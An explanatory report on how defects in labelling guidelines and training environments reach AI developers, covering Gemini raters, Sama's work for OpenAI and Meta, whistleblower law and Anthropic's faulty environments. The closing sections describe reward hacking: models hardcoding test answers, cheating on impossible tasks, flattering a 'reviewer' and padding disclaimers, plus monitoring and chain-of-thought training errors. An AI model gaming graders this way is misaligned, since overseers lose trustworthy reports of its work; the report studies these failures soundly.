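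According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, the change came from Google and GlobalLogic passed it on. Previously, a rater with no scientific background could skip a specialised question about cardiology. After the change, raters could skip a prompt only if essential material was missing, such as the whole answer, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One rater objected in an internal message that the point of skipping was surely to improve accuracy "by giving it to someone better".

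In Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters also give valuable feedback on style and format. She said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help Google measure how well its systems work. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports Google's explanation that the new wording need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters judge only what they understand.

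This is a reasonable defence if the rating form has separate scores for accuracy and style. A rater can tell that an answer about heart disease is badly laid out without knowing whether it is true. But if the form also has an overall score, a clear, confident answer that gives the wrong dose may still score highly on it. The published accounts don't describe the form. Averaging many ratings cancels out mistakes that go in different directions, but if most raters without medical training take confidence for accuracy, their average will still be too high for answers that are confident and wrong, however many raters Google uses.

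Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a test it had released that week, which checks a model's answers for accuracy against material supplied with the question. The test can't replace a specialist when the user supplies no such material.

Google's raters had faced medical questions before. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* discusses the guidelines for Bard, as Gemini was then called, and mentions a training example about doses of the blood pressure drug lisinopril. In some cases, the guidelines asked workers to rely on what they knew or a quick web search and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Such demands are common in the industry. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87 per cent of the American data workers said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

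GlobalLogic did have people with more expertise. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* describes the company's "super raters", many of whom reportedly had master's degrees or doctorates. It is unknown whether skipped prompts ever went to them. More than 200 contractors, including some super raters, lost their jobs in August 2025.

A rater could therefore record doubts about an answer in a note and raise doubts about the rule in an internal message. Skipping a task automatically keeps an uninformed rating out of the data, but a rating with a note stays in until someone reads the note and filters the rating out. No report specifies who read the notes or whether Google used them in its calculations.

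The case gives a rare upper limit on how long raters' objections took to reach a developer. GlobalLogic announced the change the week before TechCrunch's report, and Google had replied by 19 December. Google therefore knew of the objections within two weeks at most, though perhaps only because someone had shown internal messages to a journalist. There is no record of whether its safety staff knew.

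### Why agreement hides a wrong rule

Vendors and researchers often judge labels by how well labellers agree. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives the usual reasoning, which is that people who agree probably understand the guidelines in the same way and apply them consistently. That reasoning is sound, but agreement doesn't show whether the guidelines are right. In the car industry, labellers disagreed about which pedestrians were "relevant", which revealed that the rule was vague. When a rule is clear but mistaken, labellers can all apply it in the same way, so there may be no disagreement to reveal the problem.

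In a hypothetical project, ten labellers judge the same 100 chatbot answers about doses of medicine. The developer wants to know whether each dose is right. To save time, the vendor has told the labellers to mark an answer acceptable if it cites a website on an approved list and unacceptable if it doesn't, and all ten follow this rule.

| Answer | Label from all ten | Dose is right | Dose is wrong |
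|---|---|---|---|
| Cites an approved site | Acceptable | 54 | 6 |
| Cites another site or none | Unacceptable | 28 | 12 |

The formula for kappa, the measure of agreement that Saeeda and colleagues used, is:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed share of label pairs that match, and Pₑ is the share expected to match by chance. The labellers mark 60 per cent of answers acceptable, so Pₑ is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. They always agree, so P is 1 and kappa is also 1, its highest possible value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, counts anything above 0.8 as strong agreement.

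Yet only 66 of the 100 labels are right. A pharmacist who checked the doses would agree with each labeller on those 66. They would agree on about 56 by chance, so kappa between the pharmacist and each labeller is 0.22.

Suppose one of the ten is a nurse who ignores the shortcut and judges every dose correctly. Kappa for the group falls to 0.86, which is still strong. The nurse disagrees with all nine colleagues on 34 answers, and a majority vote overrides the nurse each time. A vendor that removes people who often disagree with the rest would dismiss the nurse, the only labeller doing what the developer wanted.

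Real projects show similar pressure. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers blamed workers for widespread disagreement and refused to pay many of them, although unclear instructions were a more likely cause. One of their interviewees had worked on trial transcripts, marking passages that stereotyped women. The team chose to label longer passages to increase agreement. Repeated remarks within a passage would then count only once, even though repetition affects listeners.

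Test items with known answers don't help if the vendor derived those answers from the same rule, since the nurse would fail those items too. Other common checks test whether labellers are paying attention. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that researchers collecting preference ratings used attention tests, asked for written reasons for 28 per cent of choices in the main phase and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed the checks. Written reasons could expose a bad rule if a reader looked for one. For example, a labeller might write that an answer cited an unapproved site, but an auditor looking for carelessness would accept that reason as proof of diligence.

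A better check is to have a specialist judge some items without seeing the guidelines. If the pharmacist judged ten randomly chosen answers from the 100, the chance that none conflicted with the labels would be only about 1 per cent. A widely applied wrong rule is much easier to find this way than the ten scattered heart-medicine errors in the earlier example. But the specialist has to know what the developer wants, and the vendor's reviewers may not.

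### Instructions that both companies can see

A shared document with a recorded history would let a developer see which instructions labellers are following. If every label also carried the version number of the instructions, the developer could find all the labels made under a bad rule. These records would also help in disputes about who asked for what, such as the one over instructions for collecting images for OpenAI. Clear instructions take time to write but may save some of that time later, since *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) names current instructions as a main cause of delay and rework in labelling medical images.

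Keeping the shared document would slow work only slightly, but someone would have to enter every answer that a manager gives in a chat. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because detailed instructions can reveal a model's weaknesses, as Scale's exposed files for Google did, and a vendor may not want a customer to see methods that it also uses for that customer's competitors. Limiting access to named people and keeping a separate document for each customer would reduce both risks. The document also does little good if nobody at the developer reads it, so changes would have to trigger a message to a particular person.

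Requiring the developer to approve changes would force someone to read them. Anthropic would probably have seen Surge's list before any labeller used it. The requirement would not have stopped the new rule at GlobalLogic, which came from Google, unless a medical specialist or a member of the safety staff also had to approve it.

Approval slows down good changes as much as bad ones. If 100 labellers each rate 40 answers a day and approval takes three days, they produce 12,000 ratings under the old rule while they wait. A vendor could limit the damage by suspending the affected tasks without approval, but would still need approval to introduce a new rule. Minor changes of wording could go through without it. More people at the developer would have to see the vendor's working documents, which adds some risk of a leak. Developers may also have a legal reason not to approve instructions, because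 a company that has approved a list of copyrighted websites can't later deny involvement.

GlobalLogic's raters once had something close to a "cannot judge" option. Such an option is useful as a warning only if someone counts how often labellers use it. If the share of skipped cardiology prompts rose from 2 to 20 per cent after a change in the guidelines, the developer's data staff would have good reason to review the change, and the figures could also go to safety staff because the subject is medical. These counts reveal almost nothing confidential, but sending the skipped prompts to outside specialists lets more people see them.

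Having specialists rate the items that labellers skip also takes time. If labellers skip 5 per cent of 4,000 daily ratings and a specialist needs 15 minutes for each, the work takes 50 hours a day, enough for six or seven full-time specialists. Without them, the hardest questions go unanswered. In an experiment with speech clips, *Millionaire* (2018) found that most people skipped the difficult clips and answered several easy ones, so there were very few wrong answers but little information about the difficult clips.

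To prevent this, some buyers penalize workers for skipping questions. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) describes a study in which workers had their whole assignment rejected if they skipped more than three questions, a rule that gives workers a reason to guess instead.

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a bonus that encourages workers to skip questions when they are not sure enough of the answer. The buyer chooses how sure a worker should be before answering, for example 75 per cent. On hidden test questions, each right answer then multiplies the bonus by 1/0.75, or 1.33, a skip leaves it unchanged and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker who is 60 per cent sure would multiply the bonus by 0.8 on average (0.6 × 1.33) by answering, so should skip. At 90 per cent, the average is 1.2, so the worker should answer.

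Shah and Zhou tested this in nine experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 35 workers in each group. Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they answered than workers under ordinary payment, at a similar or lower total cost. When Shah and Zhou combined several workers' answers by majority vote, the skip option still reduced errors in most cases, often by half or more. They call these experiments preliminary. The method requires questions with definite answers, and the buyer must already know some of those answers.

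Errors in the buyer's own answers would make matters worse. The nurse in the invented project would lose the whole bonus on the first test question where the shortcut gave the wrong label. The nurse wouldn't choose "cannot judge" either, having been able to judge the dose. The form would need a separate option for "the rule gives the wrong answer here", and someone at the developer would have to investigate even when only one labeller in ten chose it.

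## Sama's workers and their customers OpenAI and Meta

A button for reporting bad rules is of little use to labellers who expect to lose work for using it. Labellers at Sama, a San Francisco company that did much of its labelling in Nairobi, had some reason to expect this. In 2022 Sama's staff objected to a request from OpenAI, and in 2026 some of its labellers told journalists what they had seen in recordings from Meta's smart glasses. Both times the customer's work ended within weeks, and people who had raised no concern lost out along with those who had.

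### The image pilot for OpenAI

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages describing violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labelled passages to train a detector for such material, which it later built into ChatGPT. Around three dozen people worked on the project, under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the Sama employees involved.

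In February 2022 Sama started a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. According to a billing document, Sama delivered 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, and some of them fell into category C4, OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse.

The companies disagree about what OpenAI asked for. Sama says the agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories only after work had begun. OpenAI says it never intended to collect C4 material and instructs its employees to avoid it. It says the matter was a miscommunication that it cleared up as soon as Sama told it about the attempt to collect such images. OpenAI also says it did not open the files, so it could not confirm whether they included any C4 images.

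Both accounts could be largely true. For example, an OpenAI employee might have sent a full list of categories without marking the ones to leave out. The instructions would probably settle the question, but neither company has published them.

| Date | Who told whom |
|---|---|
| February 2022, day unknown | OpenAI sends Sama the additional instructions, by Sama's account |
| February, day unknown | Sama's East Africa team raises concerns with its executives "right away", by Sama's account |
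| Day unknown | Sama tells OpenAI that it has tried to collect C4 images |
| 17 February | Sama's chief executive tells senior colleagues that the OpenAI work will wind down |
| Late February | Sama's human resources staff tell the labellers |
| March | Sama delivers its last labelled data, eight months early |

If the team's concerns prompted the chief executive's message, they had reached Sama's leadership at most 16 days after the pilot began. How long Sama took to tell OpenAI is less certain, because neither company has given the date. OpenAI's statement seems to imply that the warning came after the images had arrived but before anyone had opened them. Escalation within OpenAI may have taken no time, because the people who ordered the images may have been safety staff. OpenAI described the images as part of its work on safer systems but did not name a department.

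Four Sama employees told Perrigo that their managers gave a different reason for the cancellation. The managers blamed TIME's investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook, published on 14 February, three days before the chief executive's message. Both reasons may have played a part. But a labeller who believes the managers learns that publicity makes people lose work, whereas in Sama's public account the company backed staff who objected to an illegal request.

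In either version, most of the labellers moved to other projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70, while others lost their jobs. The most junior earned a basic salary of about $170 a month. Some may have been relieved, since all four interviewees said the texts had scarred them mentally, but one recalled telling the managers that the work was how they provided for their families. Sama also dismissed the employees who had accepted OpenAI's request without proper vetting. Although staff had reported the problem promptly and executives had acted on it, labellers on an unrelated text project also lost pay or jobs.

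Labellers could also send everyday questions to OpenAI, but they couldn't rely on getting an answer. In early March, a labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if a character's consent was ambiguous. The document containing the question doesn't include an answer, and OpenAI declined to comment. Sama was already winding the project down, which may explain why the answer is missing.

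OpenAI also appears to have known little about the labellers' working conditions. Three labellers told Perrigo that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama put the number at 70, or one every eight minutes or so. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, so if the labellers' figures are right, they would have had to skim the longest ones. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty. If that understanding came from Sama's managers, OpenAI had no independent way of learning that labellers were rushing.

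### Recordings from Meta's glasses

Sama announced in January 2023 that it was giving up text and moderation work to focus on labelling images. One of its later projects was for Meta, whose Ray-Ban glasses have a camera, a microphone and an AI assistant. The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an exposé of this work on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses*.

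Labellers told the newspapers that they had watched footage of people undressing, leaving the bathroom naked and having sex, and that bank cards were sometimes visible. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* summarises the findings and adds that the labellers checked transcripts of conversations with the assistant, some about crimes.

Former Meta employees told the newspapers that the company is not supposed to train its AI on sensitive recordings and that software blurs the faces in them. The labellers said the blurring sometimes failed. If both accounts are right, the recordings reached Nairobi because of a defect in Meta's filters, and the labellers were well placed to notice it.

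A former Meta employee also confirmed that the algorithms "sometimes miss", especially in difficult light. If this person learned of the failures while working at Meta, the information may have reached the company with little or no delay, in which case the problem was what happened to it there. No public account shows when anyone at Meta first knew of the failures or whether the staff responsible for safety or privacy heard about them.

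Meta could act quickly once the story was out. A labeller whom Arends calls Grace was working nights for Sama at the time. She said Meta "had cleared all the queues" around midnight on the day of publication, so no more recordings arrived.

Grace also described a search for whoever had talked to the journalists. "They were like, if we find you, we are going to deal with you," she said. This is one worker's recollection. Meta and Sama did not respond to Arends's request for comment.

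On 16 April, 48 days after the exposé, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) reports that most of them worked on the project Meta had ended, and that Sama had tried without success to discuss saving the jobs. Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, said such changes were standard in the industry. Grace said that she and her colleagues heard at work that Meta had left because of the Swedish exposé.

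Meta said it cancelled its contract with Sama because they "don't meet our standards", according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. Sama replied, in a statement to the BBC quoted by NDTV, that "at no point were we notified of any failure to meet those standards". If both statements are accurate, Meta found fault with Sama's work and never told the company. Meta may also have meant confidentiality, since labellers had described private recordings to the press, but it does not seem to have specified which standards Sama had missed.

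HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) speculates that Meta had a legal motive and wanted to distance itself from the place where the alleged privacy breaches had happened. Kenya's data protection commissioner had confirmed an investigation on 31 March, a little over two weeks before the redundancy notices. In the United States, buyers of the glasses sued in March over Meta's privacy promises. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) reports that their lawyers extended the case on 31 August to people the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. Meta denies the allegations, on which no court has ruled, and says it filters the data to help remove identifying information.

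Sama was liquidating in November, according to TIME (2026). Its managers are among the few people who could say when labellers first complained about the recordings and whether anyone passed the complaints on to Meta.

### What a labeller stands to lose

Going to the press stopped the recordings from coming. The queues emptied within hours, and regulators began to ask questions. Managers had reportedly threatened the leakers, then named the exposé as the reason for 1,108 redundancies. It is unproven that the exposé caused the job losses, but the possibility could be enough to deter a labeller from speaking.

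Reporting a defect can leave a labeller worse off even when the risk of dismissal is small. Grace earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month before tax, about $230. If a report carried a 5 per cent risk of dismissal and finding another job took six months, the expected loss would be 9,000 shillings, nearly a third of a month's pay. The labeller would gain nothing from a better model. A report that might end the whole contract also puts colleagues' jobs at risk, so a considerate person has even more reason to stay silent.

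A group of 185 former Facebook moderators is suing Sama and Meta for $1.6 billion over alleged unlawful dismissal and blacklisting, according to News Ghana's *Meta Ends Sama Contract, Leaving Over 1,100 Kenyan Workers Jobless*. They also allege that Meta told Sama's successor, Majorel, not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The case is about working conditions and union organising, not reports of defects, but labellers who believe the allegation will think that speaking up could prevent them from getting work anywhere in the local industry.

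Fear across a whole team can greatly lengthen relay time. Suppose 20 labellers notice the same fault, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in any given week. The chance that at least one of them reports it that week is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent, and the first report takes about a week and a half on average. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.5 per cent, the average wait rises to more than ten weeks. The calculation assumes that the labellers decide independently, but one search for leakers can frighten all 20 at once.

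Many people wait to speak publicly until they have less to lose. Richard Mathenge, who had classified toxic text for OpenAI at Sama, went public in May 2023 as one of 150 workers who voted to found a union of African content moderators, TIME reported. Sama's work for OpenAI had ended 14 months earlier. The four employees who spoke to Perrigo stayed anonymous. Such accounts can inform the public about an industry, but they come too late to keep a defect out of a model.

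Confidentiality agreements also delay reports. According to The Decoder, Sama's labellers had signed extensive agreements, worked under cameras and could not bring their phones into the office. They said anyone who asked questions risked being fired. A worker in that position can't easily ask a lawyer, or a friend at another vendor, whether a recording is normal for this kind of work. They may not even know whether emailing the customer would break the agreement, although the customer already has the recording.

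Some of this secrecy protects the people in the recordings. A ban on phones, for example, stops labellers from photographing a stranger's bank card or bedroom. But a vendor can forbid labellers to take material out of the building and still let them report problems to the developer. At Sama, a safe way to report would have been technically simple because the labellers worked in Meta's software. A report button there could have sent reports to Meta without going through Sama's managers. Labellers would have had to trust it, though, and Grace said Meta's system also tracked their productivity and even their bathroom breaks.

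### Low pay and unpaid waiting in the United States

These pressures exist in rich countries too. For their 2025 study, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Of those surveyed, 86 per cent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

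The figures on waiting time bear most on whether workers report defects. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid when there were no tasks. A vendor can therefore punish a worker by sending them less work, and the worker may never find out whether a report was the cause. Time limits also discourage reports. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, let alone report a fault in it.

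AWU-CWA and TechEquity call on AI companies and their contractors to let workers organise without fear of violating restrictive confidentiality agreements. Their headline figures do not include the share of workers who noticed a defect and did not report it. The link between low pay and late reports is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Even if the 160 workers surveyed were a random sample, a figure near 50 per cent could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to answer it. The results are good evidence that many American data workers can't afford to lose hours, but weaker evidence of how many.

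### Whom the law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for certain reports. These laws often don't protect labellers, either because labellers work for a company the law doesn't cover or because a defect in training data isn't the kind of wrongdoing it covers.

| Rule | Whose reports | What the report must concern | A vendor's labeller in Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, the self-employed and people working for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Perhaps covered on paper |
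| California's SB 53 | Developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Not covered |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and failures to respond to serious dangers from it | Probably not covered |

The EU's directive, adopted in 2019, is the broadest of the three. It covers fields including privacy, consumer protection and product safety, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The recordings from Meta's glasses could qualify if they showed a breach of European privacy law. A guideline that makes a chatbot worse at medical questions would qualify only if it also broke a law the directive covers.

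The directive also covers a customer that drops a vendor. It lists blacklisting and the early cancellation of a service contract as examples of retaliation, and it extends protection to companies connected with the whistleblower through work. Once a protected person shows that they made a report and suffered harm, whoever caused the harm must prove they had other grounds. Confidentiality agreements can't override these rights. The directive normally protects a whistleblower who goes to a newspaper only if the authorities have failed to act, the public faces imminent danger, or a report to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

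The directive does not require whistleblowers to live in the EU, but national courts enforce it, and a court in Dublin or Stockholm could hardly order a firm in Nairobi to give someone their job back. A labeller might have a better claim against the customer's European subsidiary, but winning it would take a lawyer, a lot of time and proof of what happened inside two companies.

Companies with 50 or more workers in the EU must also set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and normally respond within three months. They must open the channel to their own workers but can choose whether to open it to suppliers' workers, so a developer can comply without giving labellers any direct channel.

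California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It protects employees of companies that train the most powerful models, and only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover labellers at vendors. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Older state law does protect vendors' employees in California who report suspected breaches of the law, but not genuine freelancers.

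Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would help American gig workers most, because it covers independent contractors and prevents companies from using private agreements to waive whistleblowers' rights. It would probably not cover workers in Nairobi, because American courts presume that federal laws apply only within the United States unless Congress says otherwise. In 2006 a federal appeals court relied on this presumption to reject the claim of an Argentine who had reported suspected fraud at foreign subsidiaries of Boston Scientific, an American company.

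Kenyan workers therefore depend mainly on Kenyan law. The Employment Act forbids employers from dismissing a worker for making a complaint against them, unless the complaint is irresponsible and unfounded. Redundancy is harder to contest. Techweez's *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (2026) reports a ruling that employers must prove a job has become unnecessary. Sama could probably have proved that, since the labellers' work ended with the contract.

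Meta made the decision that ended the jobs. In the moderators' case, it has argued that it did not employ them and that Kenyan courts have no jurisdiction over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal has ruled that it can be sued in Kenya. If the moderators win, customers may have to think harder about the consequences of ending a contract after workers complain, but a win would not establish that labellers have a right to report defects.

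Developers' own policies could fill part of the gap, but they tend to be written for the developers' staff. For example, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a way for "staff" to report anonymously that the company was not following the policy. A vendor's labellers would not normally count as staff. Even a policy that included them would bind only the developer, so the vendor could still dismiss them or cut their hours unless its contract with the developer prohibited this.

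Such a contract could also say that confidentiality agreements do not cover reports to the developer, and that the developer will keep paying labellers while it investigates. If all 1,108 workers Sama made redundant earned as much as Grace, a month's wages for them would have totalled about $255,000. The developer would need to check each report quickly, both because some labellers might make false reports to get paid time off and because a real defect could be reaching the model in the meantime.

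## Faulty training environments at Anthropic

A labeller who finds a defect can decide whether to risk reporting it, but no labeller is present once a model starts training in an environment. The model attempts each task many times and a program scores the attempts, so the model is often the first to encounter a faulty grader. It gets a high score for exploiting the fault and usually nothing for reporting it. The developer's staff then have to notice the fault from the records of the attempts or from the model's later behaviour. In August 2026 Anthropic described how its staff had tried to do this and where they had failed.

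### How a grader rewards cheating

Suppose a developer buys a task in which a model has to write a program that counts the working days between two dates. The grader runs the program on five pairs of dates and checks the results. A correct program has to handle weekends, holidays and leap years. But if the model can read the tests, it can instead write five lines that each return the expected number for one pair. This program passes every test but is useless for any other dates. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes the same trick in a June 2026 account of common faults in vendors' environments.

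The grader for the coding exercises in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of reward hacking, accepts a program that quits before the first test runs, because it counts any exit without an error as a success. The researchers also deliberately made the tests wrong in all 103 problems, so a program can pass only by cheating.

Developers often train with methods that compare several attempts at the same task. In one widely used method, GRPO, each attempt gets an advantage:

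A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's score (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), m is the average score of all the attempts, and s is the standard deviation of those scores. Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table shows what happens with 16 attempts at the working-days task.

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
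|---|---|---|
| 4 honest solutions and 4 cheats | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 honest solution and 1 cheat | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 cheat | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| None | – | 0 |

The formula treats cheats and honest solutions alike, and it favours a passing attempt most when few attempts pass. If a task is too hard or its tests are wrong, the only passing attempt may be a cheat, and training then reinforces that cheat more strongly than it would on an easy task.

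This also undermines a common check. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to solve a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts before they trained on it. A task that no attempt passes may be impossible, and it teaches the model nothing anyway. But if the grader is weak, a cheat counts as a success, so an impossible task can pass the check. Asking a second person to solve the task without seeing the answer, as one founder suggested, is more reliable but much slower.

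Hidden tests help because the five-line program would fail if the grader also tried dates that the model had never seen. Anthropic used such tests for its system card on Claude Opus 4.6, the report it published with that model, and found no cheating on coding problems that had often led earlier models to cheat. However, Opus 4.6 cheated half the time on problems that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible. When Anthropic asked the model in the prompt to say if a task was unreasonable or a test was wrong, the rate fell to 23 per cent.

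Faulty environments can also mislead a model that doesn't cheat. In one of Auriel W's examples, a simulated customer database returns data several minutes out of date. The model makes a sensible decision based on that data, loses points and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Auriel W's rule is that if an environment fails more than 5 per cent of the time, the developer should repair it before blaming the model. Long tasks make it hard to stay below that rate. If a task takes 100 calls to the simulated software and one call in 1,000 goes wrong, nearly 10 per cent of attempts contain an error.

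### Small vendors and large orders

Developers have been buying environments very quickly. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Mercor, Surge and other companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data now sell environments too. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cites a Scale manager who said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

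*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counts more than 35 specialised vendors, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. An engineer at such a company could probably tell the customer's researchers about a broken grader the same day, if the vendor weren't afraid of losing its only customer.

The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel also give findings and estimates on how three developers buy training environments. They believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often a new vendor's first customer, and advises some vendors on how to build environments. To keep this manageable, Anthropic reportedly requires most vendors to use set software frameworks and has its own platform for working with them. OpenAI seems to use fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, researchers from different teams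 drive the purchases. The analysts do not say whether vendors can report defects through Anthropic's platform.

Buyers are unimpressed with much of what they get. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that vendors have an AI build a poor copy of a real site. Founders of environment companies said that a grader needs many rounds of work before it resists reward hacking, and that maintaining quality while growing was their main difficulty. Finding experts was easier than managing them. A researcher at a smaller developer wondered how a vendor could be sure its contractors weren't using language models, and Mercor's reviewers have the same worry on OpenAI's projects.

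Buyers probably miss faults too, because the orders are so large and move so quickly. If a developer spent $1 billion on tasks at $2,000 each, it would get 500,000 tasks. Checking each for 15 minutes would take 125,000 hours, or a year's work for about 70 people. At $200 a task, it would take about 700 people. When researchers do the buying, the checkers are experts in machine learning but often not in the subject of the task. They can see that a simulated website crashes or that someone has left the answers in an open folder, but they are much less likely to see that the grader for a tax return accepts a deduction an accountant would reject. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that knowledge of the subject mattered more than machine-learning skill for writing tasks, and the same is presumably true of checking them.

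A researcher in a hurry can still check whether the environment runs and whether the model's score rises during training, but the score also rises when the model learns to cheat. Nobody has published a count of the faults that buyers miss this way, so the argument is based on what is known about how they buy environments.

A fault that isn't caught can last a long time. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites for about $20,000 each and reuses them for later models. It also keeps records of earlier attempts and feeds them into other stages of training. If a model cheated in some of those attempts, a later model could learn to cheat from the records even after someone had repaired the grader.

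Faults can also spread from one developer to another. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that Chinese developers buy environments that Anthropic or OpenAI have already used, because first versions often have bugs and the buyers don't want to waste money finding them. This is a reasonable way to avoid crashes and poor-quality data, but an environment can improve a model's skills and still have a grader that the model can fool. There is no public sign that vendors warn earlier customers when a later one finds a fault.

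### Three days of training undone

Anthropic had been dealing with reward hacking for more than a year. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company noticed only late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was prone to it. Anthropic then began building monitoring tools, which grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

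In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic attributes this to other environments whose prompts did mention one. Staff also noticed that the model had learned to get more of a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers.

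Hidden tests would not catch either habit. As the blog Astral Codex Ten understands him, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes between automatic tests, which a model can defeat outright, and graders that judge an answer against a rubric, which it can only flatter or influence. The behaviour in February looks like an attempt to please the second kind of grader, much as a chatbot gives compliments after learning from ratings that people like them.

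Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to a copy of the model saved before it picked up the habits, and changed the environments. Changing the environments alone would have left the habits in the model, as correcting the ratings did in the heart-medicine example.

The habits had appeared within the three days that the rollback discarded, so staff noticed them within about three days. The faults in the environments may have been much older. If nobody outside Anthropic had noticed them first, relay time was zero. Anthropic has not mentioned a vendor building any of the environments.

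### The freeze in April

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. The automatic review flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on each flag. Faults accumulated faster than staff could filter or repair them.

The company also found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised some models for their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is doing. It traced the error to several misconfigurations in its own software. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical online post, cites Anthropic's figure that the error affected about 8 per cent of chains of thought for Claude Mythos, and adds that it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A developer can evidently take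 a long time to discover a fault even when it is in-house and no supplier has anything to hide.

In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and wrote a specification that every environment and reward must follow. During the pause, the employees in charge of each environment had to test and repair it. Anthropic also replaced its review process, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return to training.

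During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in the production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Anthropic has not published how many of the flagged environments came from vendors. It describes itself as "producing" environments, which may or may not include the ones it buys. The 10 per cent figure therefore can't be used as an error rate for vendors, and it doesn't show whether any vendor knew of a fault and failed to report it. It also doesn't show how much training took place in the faulty environments, since a model may spend far more time in some than in others.

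Other developers have found many faults when they checked their training environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on another model's training, lists 305 repairs across 114 collections of environments. Several of the faults were in widely available public collections. One collection let the model find the official fix in the code's history, and another contained tasks with no instructions. The team had audited its environments beforehand, but it writes that "the real test came during training", when an increasingly capable model was optimizing its score.

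Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed a monitor's correct alarms as false, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It does not say how often this happened or how long the delays lasted. The faults had already been detected and the warnings had reached the developer, so the remaining delay was escalation time, unless the reviewers were safety staff. Anthropic does not say which team they were on.

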